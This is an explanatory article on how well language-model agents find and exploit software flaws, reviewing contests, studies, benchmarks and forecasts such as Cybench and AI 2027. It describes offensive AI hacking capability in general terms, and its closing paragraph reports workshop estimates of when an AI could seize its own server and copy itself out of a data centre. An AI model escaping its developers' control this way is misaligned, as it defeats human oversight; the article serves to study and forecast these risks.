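# Expectations of AI hacking ability: forecasts, practitioners' experience and test results

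## Finding flaws, writing exploits and running attacks: what is being predicted

Predictions about AI hacking concern how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find security flaws in software, turn those flaws into working attacks and break into computer networks. These models usually work as agents, which means that software lets them read files, run commands, look at the results and try again, for hours if someone pays for the computing. Since 2024 researchers, AI companies and commentators have claimed that agents will soon do this work without human help, but experienced security practitioners have often disagreed. Part of the disagreement is about the word "hacking", which covers several jobs usually done by different people.

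### From a flaw to an intrusion

A server program might ask for a user name and copy whatever the user sends into a space in memory that holds 64 characters, without checking the length. If the user sends 300 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow. It is a bug, and it is also a vulnerability if an outsider can use it to make the program do something its owner did not intend.

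The first step is vulnerability discovery, in which someone finds the flaw by reading the code or by sending the program long inputs and watching for a crash. A well-meaning finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people who look after the program. They have to triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, whether an outsider can reach the faulty line, and how much damage could follow. A report of a flaw that turns out not to be one is a false positive. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a US centre that coordinates such reports, assigns this checking to the software's vendor or to a coordinator, not to the finder. A tool that makes flaws easy to find can therefore create a lot of work for the people who check the reports.

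A confirmed flaw often gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that has run since 1999. The finder asks an authorised organisation for the number and describes the type of flaw and the product. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, that organisation may reject the request, and the vendor may dispute the entry even after publication. So a CVE total counts accepted reports of flaws, not attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that it has confirmed attackers use.

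Meanwhile the maintainers write and publish a patch, in this case a line or two that checks the length of the name. The patch protects only those who install it, and CERT/CC treats deployment as a separate phase, carried out by whoever runs the software. The flaw is called a zero-day before a fix exists and an n-day once it is public, and it stays usable on every machine whose owner has not updated. Both discovering a flaw and installing its fix can take a long time. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many secure websites relied on, existed for nearly two and a half years before it was discovered in 2014. By then, an estimated half a million servers were open to theft, according to DARPA (2016), the Pentagon's research agency.

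An attacker who knows of the overflow must then work out how to use it. Any very long name may crash the server, but making the server carry out the attacker's instructions is much harder, because the overflowing data has to alter the right part of memory in the right way, and modern systems have protections meant to prevent that. This work is called exploit development, and an exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to produce an unauthorised effect. Even a good exploit gives the attacker control of only one program on one machine. An intrusion also requires a target that runs the program, a way past the target's monitoring, and a route from that first machine to something worth stealing. Some intruders don't use a software flaw at all and instead trick an employee into giving up a password.

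A tool can find far more bugs than it can exploit. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor whose company builds automated bug-finding tools, ran one of them, Mayhem, on 37,391 programs. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would open a command line on the machine, about one for every 55 bugs (Brumley, *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, 2018). Many of the other bugs may have been harmless, so the ratio doesn't measure difficulty alone, but counting every bug as an attack would have overstated the total about fiftyfold. The distinction matters as much for language models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reaches different conclusions about how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs and how well it develops exploits.

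"AI can hack" may mean that a model can find a flaw such as a missing length check, write an exploit for it, or break into a company's network and steal customer records. Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others.

### How much a claim claims

The most modest claim about any one of these skills is that a model helps an expert. For example, a researcher might spend two days on a piece of code instead of a week. The expert still picks the target and discards the model's bad output, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much the model contributed to the result.

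A stronger claim is that the model succeeds alone in a test. Testers build the environment, usually make sure that there is something to find, and count the successes, so the results depend on how they set up the test. Among the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that Epoch AI describes, ExploitBench leaves the usual security protections on, while ExploitGym turns them off. Both give the model a description of the flaw, so neither measures discovery. Scoring also differs. Some results are averages over single attempts, whereas OpenAI credits its models with solving a simulated network if any one of 16 attempts succeeds. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance, so a low score may reflect a weak model or inadequate elicitation.

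The strongest claim is that a model can successfully attack real, actively defended systems without human help. There may be no way in, and staff may notice the attempt and stop it. Evidence about such attacks is scarce and hard to interpret, because victims keep quiet, failed attempts often leave no public trace, and an investigator who finds signs of AI in an attack still has to work out what the human operator did.

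Predicting harm also requires predicting how attack and defence will keep pace with each other. In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a panel advising on US policy expects AI to favour attackers in the near term, because finding flaws, developing exploits and deceiving employees can readily be reduced to fewer, faster steps, while defenders must coordinate repairs across many systems and organisations. In the example of the user name, a model might cut the search for the overflow from weeks to minutes, but some owners would still take months to install the patch. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how the stages fit together in practice, which a test of exploit writing cannot establish. The panel also notes that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring AI's offensive or defensive skill.

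### Automation before language models

Automated tools found software flaws in bulk long before language models did. The main method is fuzzing, which feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing works without any information about what the program is for, and it would probably trigger the user-name overflow within moments. Google has offered fuzzing free to open-source projects since December 2016. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, of which 264 were potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page.

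Fuzzing, which feeds a program random data, tests only the code it can reach through a small connecting program called the fuzz target. Random data also seldom passes a check that requires, say, a valid PDF. In August 2023, Google began using language models to help fuzzing reach more code. This led to the discovery of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google thought existing human-written fuzz targets could not have exposed it. The flaw had a moderate severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

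The more ambitious attempt at automation was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines with no human help allowed. Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines* (2014) quotes the contest's manager, Mike Walker, as saying in December 2014, "I believe the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine." The following summer, Defense One (2015) asked hackers at DEF CON, the big annual conference in Las Vegas, and all of them were confident that this would take years.

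Seven systems met in the final on 4 August 2016. Over 96 rounds, each looked for flaws in programs it had never seen, patched its own copies and attacked those of its rivals. Some of the programs were complex, but they all ran on a purpose-built operating system with only seven basic operations, which made the task easier for machines. Even so, *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), co-written by members of the third-placed team, reports working exploits for only 20 of 82 programs (elsewhere the paper gives the total as 87). At least one result was surprising. According to Communications of the ACM, a machine found and proved a version of an old flaw in the Sendmail mail program that researchers had long studied as a case too hard for automatic tools.

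Brumley's Mayhem won and went straight on to play the human teams in DEF CON's own contest. Walker, now more cautious, said that any finish except last "would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555. It was only about 1,300 points behind the next team and, by Brumley's account, had been ahead of some teams for two of the three days. The hackers' 2015 prediction about the following year was right. Walker had said "soon" without giving a date, so no single result could prove him wrong.

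After the final, he compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight and called it "just the beginning of a revolution in software security" (DARPA, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). Progress was then slower. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues concluded that the machines failed at some simple tasks because these required understanding what a program was for, so they brought in human help. With non-experts assisting, their system found 56 bugs in a set of 85 programs, compared with 36 on its own. DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, began only in 2023.

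That contest moved to real open-source software, mostly with planted flaws, and gave the teams language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". Cybersecurity Dive reported that teams in the 2025 final found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest's records, counts 63 planted flaws in the scored challenges and 25 real ones found. It also reports a rerun of the contest with plain fuzzing under good laboratory conditions, which found 34 of the 63. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, and *SoK* credits language models for most of that gain. The models could work out what format an input needed, or which condition had to be met to reach the faulty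 line.

These results support a narrower claim than "AI can hack", because the contest asked only for a patch and an input that triggers the flaw, typically by causing a crash. Teams did not have to build an exploit that takes control of a machine or enter a defended network. Much of the gap between them came from whether their systems kept running for the full 143 hours. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, experts found that 38 to 46 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. Once they had adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found 10 new bugs, three of them of high severity.

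### Who is judging, and from where

Software maintainers know their own code better than anyone and see the reports sent to them, good and bad, but not the flaws that finders keep to themselves or sell. Professional vulnerability researchers can try a model on real software and tell a hard exploit from an easy one, though some, like Brumley, also sell the tools. AI evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and universities can run the same task many times on many models, sometimes before release, and know exactly what help each model had, but they see only how the models perform on tests.

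Forecasters mostly work from other people's measurements. They extend trends, such as the length of task that models can complete, and attach dates and probabilities, which lets others score the forecasts later. Officials may have incident reports and intelligence that nobody else has, but they often can't publish them. The public has news reports and consumer chatbots, which may be weaker or more restricted than the systems in the news. Because people see such different evidence, a maintainer who reports no change and an evaluator who reports a large improvement can both be accurate.

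Claims about AI hacking can also describe the wrong system. Projection, as used here, means attributing to a present system an ability that people have only forecast, or a failing that only earlier systems had. Suppose a laboratory predicts that its models will be able to break into bank networks unaided by 2029. A columnist who then writes that today's chatbot can empty your account is projecting forwards. A developer who received a dozen invented bug reports from a 2024 model is projecting backwards if he deletes a 2026 model's report unread because AI makes bugs up. Either of them might turn out to be right about the present system, but neither has looked at it. The laboratory's forecast, right or wrong, is not projection, because it is openly about 2029.

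## The 2024 claim that GPT-4 could exploit published flaws

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could attack real software by itself. Given public descriptions of 15 known flaws, it exploited 13 of them, or 87 per cent (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still cited the figure without reservation. Security practitioners had disputed it almost at once, mainly because of what the agent had been given.

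### The experiment

All 15 flaws were "one-day" vulnerabilities, another name for n-days. Fang and colleagues took 14 from the CVE catalogue and added ACIDRain, an attack on databases from a 2017 academic paper, because of its complexity and severity. They used only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce in an isolated environment, which excluded flaws with vague catalogue entries or missing components. Most were in web software, such as WordPress plugins, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and a tool for running programs in separate containers. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model could not have memorised them.

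The agent was a simple 91-line program that connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a command line, a file editor, a code interpreter and a search engine. GPT-4 received the CVE description of each flaw, along with a long prompt that encouraged it to be creative and not give up. The team counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. By that measure GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the flaws, though only 40 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. It failed all five attempts on two flaws. One was in a web application whose menus it could not navigate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese.

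GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the 15 flaws. ZAP and Metasploit, two tools that security testers use to scan for known flaws, also exploited none. The comparison with these tools adds little, because the team couldn't run them on several of the flaws and noted that they cannot exploit flaws autonomously anyway.

When Fang and colleagues removed the CVE descriptions, the number of flaws GPT-4 exploited fell from 13 to one. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of those. They reported the drop in their abstract and concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. They also suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", meaning one that smaller models lack altogether, but called for more research.

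### Rohlf's objections

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, had already criticised the group's previous paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He responded to the new one on 21 April with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). A day later, Koshy recommended this response to the security mailing list Dailydave in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf* (2024).

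Rohlf's main objection was that GPT-4 could have looked up the answers. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Often that link was the first result on Google. Since the agent could search the web, it hardly mattered that most of the flaws were newer than its training data. He also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

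This is a good objection, and the paper's results partly support it. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified four flaws that it could not exploit. With descriptions, it failed on only two flaws in the whole set, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. GPT-4 apparently got more from the descriptions than the nature of the flaws, and an obvious possibility is details specific enough to search for. But looking things up can't explain every success, because GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for only 11. A record of the agent's searches would settle the matter, but the team did not publish one.

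He also objected that the flaws were easy. Most of the public exploits were only a few lines long, and one amounted to requesting a web page that exposed a secret key. Rohlf thought that choosing flaws that were easy to reproduce was probably what made the study misleading. The paper's cost estimate is based on a human expert needing about 30 minutes per flaw, which also suggests that the flaws were easy. The severity ratings don't answer the objection, since a flaw can be both critical and trivial to exploit. The objection limits what the study showed about skill, but easy flaws in unpatched web software are still useful to criminals, and Fang and colleagues put the agent's cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for the expert.

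Rohlf's last complaint was that nobody could check the work, because the team released no prompts, code or model output. OpenAI had asked the team not to publish the prompts, but the team offered to supply them on request. Rohlf replied that secrecy protected no one, because defenders should assume that attackers already have similar tools. The secrecy left outsiders unable to tell whether the agent had copied its exploits, or even whether it could read the vulnerable code.

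All three objections are valid criticisms of the evidence, but Rohlf's title goes further. An experiment that fails to prove an ability doesn't prove its absence, and his own trial, on one flaw, was much more limited than the study he was criticising. In the text he was more careful, writing that there was "still little evidence" that models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. He called the idea that AI models are dangerous for security a "false narrative", but he was referring to the models available at the time.

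Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology had similar doubts. He told Gregory (2024) that he regarded a language model as a co-pilot for hacking that still needs human instruction, and he wondered whether the study had really involved no human intervention. The Illinois group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), turned to attacking flaws without being told about them, which GPT-4 had done badly. It tested teams of agents on 14 real flaws and reported results up to 4.3 times better than those of earlier agent designs. "Zero-day" here can only mean unknown to the agents, because testers have to know about a flaw to score an attack on it. The results also could not show what the first agent had looked up, because they came from a new set of flaws.

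### Finding new flaws

A better test of discovery is whether an AI can find a flaw that nobody knows about. By October 2024, Big Sleep, an agent from Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team and Google DeepMind, had found one in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

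To make the task easier, the researchers showed the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems, because programmers who fix a bug often leave a similar one nearby. One change led the agent to a different part of the program, where SQLite could write to memory just before the start of the space set aside for it. The agent built an input that crashed the program and explained the cause. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release.

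Google Project Zero then spent 150 hours of processor time trying to find the same flaw by fuzzing, and failed. But existing fuzzing had missed it because one set-up had the relevant feature switched off and another used an older version of the code. The team called the results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well. They described one successful run and did not say how many others failed.

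Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, counted failures as well as successes when he tested OpenAI's o3 model in the spring of 2025. He had it read code from the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that handles file sharing over a network. The benchmark, described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025), was a flaw he had already found by hand. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and gave 28 false positives (his counts add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

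When Heelan gave o3 more code to read, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. Among the other reports, however, he noticed a real flaw he had not known about. To find it, o3 had to work out that one network connection could still be using a piece of memory after another had released it. The discovery also depended on Heelan, who chose the code, paid for the repeated runs and recognised the one valuable report among many worthless ones. A less experienced user might have thrown that report away.

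Neither Google's post nor Heelan's tested whether a model could turn the new flaw into a working attack. The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did not require this either. By then there was good evidence that models could help find flaws, but the 2024 dispute was about whether they could exploit them.

### Writing exploits nobody had published

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published in January 2026, describes an experiment that avoided most of the problems Rohlf had identified. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He switched on various modern protections and set different goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. Heelan reported that the agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved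 all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

The flaw was new, so there was no public exploit to look up. Heelan released his code and a technical account, and heise online's *AI and Security* singled out this openness, contrasting the study with reports of AI attacks that readers have to take on trust. The result is evidence that the agents can develop exploits for a fairly small target. It doesn't show that they could take over a browser, whose JavaScript engine is far larger and is only one of several layers an attacker has to get through.

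Forescout, a company that sells security products, has measured progress across a wider range of models. Between February and April 2025, it gave two discovery tasks and two exploit tasks to more than 50 models, including small open models and chatbots advertised on criminal forums. One discovery task was to find a simple buffer overflow. In 2026, Forescout repeated the tasks with eight models.

| Task | Passed in 2025 (over 50 models) | Passed in 2026 (8 models) |
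|---|---|---|
| First discovery task | 52% | 8 of 8 |
| Second discovery task | 45% | 8 of 8 |
| Easier exploit task | 34% | 4 of 8 |
| Harder exploit task | 7% | 2 of 8 |

Forescout said that 93 per cent of models had failed exploit development a year earlier, whereas half could now write working exploits. But the 93 per cent figure comes from the harder exploit task and the figure of half from the easier one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* repeated the comparison and put the number of models at 50, which matches only the 2025 test. The samples also differ, because for 2026 Forescout chose successors to the previous year's best models and others with strong benchmark scores. The pass rate would therefore have risen even if no model had improved.

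The more revealing change is that the models needed less help. In 2025, even the models that succeeded at the exploit tasks needed a researcher to guide them and correct their mistakes. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, completed both tasks without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex failed both because its restrictions led it to refuse them, so its results don't measure its skill.

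These were short exercises. Forescout also tried the eight models on OpenNDS, real software that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi, with five runs each. Only five of the 40 runs found a serious flaw that an attacker could use, while 28 produced false positives. Kimi K2.5, which had solved every exercise, was wrong all five times. Opus 4.6 was right in three runs, and in one of them it found a new flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed. Forescout promotes an AI security product in the same report, so its call for urgent action should be treated with some caution, though the run-by-run results it published show the models doing poorly.

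Opus 4.6's results also show how much success at writing exploits depends on the target. The model passed both of Forescout's exploit tasks, yet its developer, Anthropic, reported a near-zero success rate at autonomous exploit development in internal evaluations and described it as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Fang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4 was better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Both findings may be correct, because the difficulty of finding and exploiting a flaw varies from flaw to flaw. A key exposed on a website may be hard to find but take only one request to collect, while a memory error in a browser may be obvious from the code but take an expert weeks to exploit.

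### From patch to exploit

In June 2026, Anthropic tested its models on already published flaws, with harder targets and without web access. An attacker can compare a program before and after a security update to see which code changed, then work backwards to the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this, with the safeguards on its public models turned off.

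They began with 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no written advisory or internet connection. The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the new one. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 for 11. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic has not released generally, managed 14.

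The models then had to turn the crashes into exploits that could read a secret file the engine could not normally access. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight flaws, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours, counting only its fastest attempt at each flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, typically took 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code. But the researchers ran the engine separately from the rest of the browser, so the exploits did not have to get past Firefox's other defences.

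The second set contained 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of its code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and gained full control through eight, at a total cost of $15,700. No other model gained control through any of them. Microsoft had rated exploitation of one of the eight "unlikely". All 21 flaws let someone with an ordinary account on the machine take it over, so an attacker would first need another way in.

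Xiao and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, the successful work cost several times that sum, and specialists had built the test environment and prepared the files. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and few outsiders had the access needed to repeat the work. Xiao and colleagues add that a real attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) rates AI's effect across the whole course of an attack as a more pronounced risk than the writing of exploits at scale.

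As evidence about exploit writing, though, the study is much stronger than the one from 2024. The models couldn't search for a published exploit, and the researchers checked the Firefox exploits against both versions of the engine and reran the Windows ones on a fresh machine. The Illinois group had shown only that GPT-4 could often carry out an attack on simple software when it had a description of the flaw and a search engine. Their title suggested that GPT-4 could also work out the exploit itself, but nothing they published established that. Other models could do so by 2026, so the broader claim was premature, but it is still unclear whether GPT-4 ever could. Rohlf's doubts about GPT-4 can't be used to judge what Mythos Preview can do.

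## The 2025 forecasts of AI hacking skill

Around the end of 2024, some forecasters made testable predictions, with numbers and dates, about what AI models would do next. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, surveyed people on how AI systems would score on several tests by the end of 2025. Most respondents expected AI to advance quickly, but their median forecast for the one hacking test was 20 percentage points too low.

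### The AI Digest survey

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report that 421 people took part in the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. A few well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in their followers.

According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73 per cent of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The organisers asked about experience in AI but not in security, so we can't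 tell from the survey what professional hackers or defenders expected.

The hacking test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional-level competitions. In a CTF task, the player has to retrieve a hidden string, often by exploiting a weakness that the organisers built in. The fastest human team to solve each task took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. One of the easy tasks is to find text hidden in a malicious script. A much harder one is to get past a filter that protects a web application and then run commands on its server. The survey used "unguided" scores, for which a model must complete each task without the intermediate steps that Cybench can supply as checkpoints.

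Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market based on the same question, allowed a system up to ten attempts at a task. The system could not cost more than paying a person to do the same work, or use the internet where human competitors could not. The organisers could adjust a score if the model had learned the answers in training, which was a real possibility because the 40 tasks had been public since August 2024. Rohlf had raised a similar objection about GPT-4 and published exploits.

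The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35 per cent. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 per cent, but the actual score was 82 per cent. The score rose by 47 percentage points, compared with the 27 that the median forecast implied.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because a score cannot pass 100 and the last few tasks are usually the hardest. Going from 45 to 55 per cent removes less than a fifth of a model's failures, while going from 85 to 95 per cent removes two thirds of them. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of a score *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve over time, and on the log-odds scale that curve becomes a straight line. For Cybench the values are:

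- 35 per cent: ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62
- 62 per cent: ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49
- 82 per cent: ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52

The median forecast implied a rise of 1.11, and the actual rise was 2.14, about 1.9 times as much. At a steady pace on this scale, the best score would have passed 62 per cent in early July 2025, half a year earlier than forecast. The same calculation works for the survey's other three tests with percentage scores.

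| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual progress as a multiple of forecast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 24 per cent in mathematics and 71.7 per cent in software. With those starting scores, the multiples are about 1.0 for mathematics and 0.5 for software. Respondents therefore expected too much progress at fixing software and too little at hacking. A general tendency to underrate AI can't explain the Cybench result.

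Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the final score. Of the 130 valid ranges for Cybench, 70 per cent contained the final score of 82 per cent.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Epoch AI offered two explanations, based on the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Respondents may have relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. They may also have expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test invites scrutiny.

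A forecast from April 2025 supports the explanation about trends. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) fitted a logistic curve to Cybench scores and projected 80 per cent for December 2025, two points below the result. But Dean helped organise the survey and published his forecast more than two months after it closed, so he had more information than the respondents.

People who expected very fast progress would also have done well on Cybench without studying its trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names three staff members who finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 and did particularly well on Cybench. Each one's worst result relative to other forecasters was on a test of software or AI research, where they had predicted too much progress. They may have expected fast progress in every area and been right about hacking. They may not be typical of the project's staff,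 because they chose to publish their names with their forecasts.

The starting score was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Adding the median forecast's rise of 1.11 in log-odds to this score gives a forecast of about 71 per cent, which would nearly halve the 20-point error. Actual progress from 45 per cent was about 1.5 times the median forecast's rise in log-odds. This correction assumes that respondents reasoned from the score they were given. If many were only judging how hard the test looked, as Epoch AI suggests, a more recent starting score would have helped less.

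Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Some respondents may well have had it in mind, but a government institute had published the o1 score, so a high score could have become public even if the company said nothing. The median respondent in the same survey also thought OpenAI would probably raise its own rating of its models' hacking ability. Widespread belief in corporate secrecy should have lowered that forecast too.

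### OpenAI's cyber risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in 2023, rated dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. The cybersecurity rating was low when the survey opened, and the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that it would reach medium by the end of 2025. It did so within a few months, when OpenAI rated Deep Research, a system that carries out long research tasks on the web, as medium. This one outcome is only weak evidence that 60 per cent was a good estimate, since it would have supported a forecast of 90 per cent even more.

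OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The new version tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, and no longer tracks persuasion. The change made some forecasts hard to score. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the survey's question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks unresolved because the definitions had changed, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. This problem did not affect the cybersecurity question because Deep Research had reached medium before the change.

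Under the new framework, OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, as its first model at the Critical level. The High and Critical ratings came only seven months apart, but they can't be added to the earlier rise from low to medium, which was measured on a different scale. OpenAI also defines the levels and rates its own models, and a precautionary rating means only that it could not confidently rule the ability out.

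### AI 2027's hacking forecast

Dean's 80 per cent projection was part of a much bolder forecast, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve at an accelerating rate. Dean's supplement covers hacking and the security of AI companies. Its figures are for the best internal model of the leading US company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain. He expected it to be ahead of any model the public could see.

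Cybench would soon be too easy to measure such models, so Dean defined a "hacking horizon". If an AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person professional team an hour, at no greater cost, its horizon is one hour. To estimate the horizon from Cybench results, he reasoned that competition tasks are clearer than real ones, so solving nearly all the competition tasks of a given length should correspond to solving about half of the real ones. He then divided the time by five, because competition tasks always have a solution, whereas a team facing a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. By this conversion, an AI that solves all of Cybench, including the 25-hour task, has a horizon of five hours.

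| Date | Projected Cybench score | Projected hacking horizon | Assumed speed of AI research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 times |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 times |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

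The early part of the table implies that the horizon doubles about every five months, a rate that can be compared with the UK AI Security Institute's measurements. For dates beyond what Cybench can measure, Dean assumed that hacking skill would grow in step with the automation of AI research. His last horizon equals a century of work by the five-person team, at 2,000 working hours a year. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI will be speeding up research a thousandfold by then, and the accurate Cybench projection for 2025 is no evidence for that assumption.

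Even the comparison for 2025 is imperfect. The 82 per cent was a public score, so if internal models were ahead, as Dean expected, his forecast was probably slightly too low. The 50-minute horizon is much harder to check, because someone would have to time top five-person teams on a representative set of real hacking tasks. *AI 2027* was less accurate about software. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

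Dean also expressed the forecast as the number of top hackers that an AI could replace, which he defined by tasks that the AI completes 95 per cent of the time. For August 2027, he multiplied the 400-hour horizon by five people and divided by an eight-hour day, which gives 250 hackers. But the horizon requires only a 50 per cent success rate, and he did not adjust for the difference, so the figure is probably too high by his own definition.

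Some of the forecast drew on polls of security professionals at two workshops. In Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's AI model before 2030. In January 2025, participants in a ten-person online session estimated how skilled an AI would have to be to take control of its own server in a data centre built to withstand ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Their combined estimate was that it would have to handle tasks that take an expert team 271 days. To copy itself out of the data centre, it would have to handle tasks that take such a team 303 days. Dean expected OpenBrain's AI to reach roughly that level around October 2027.

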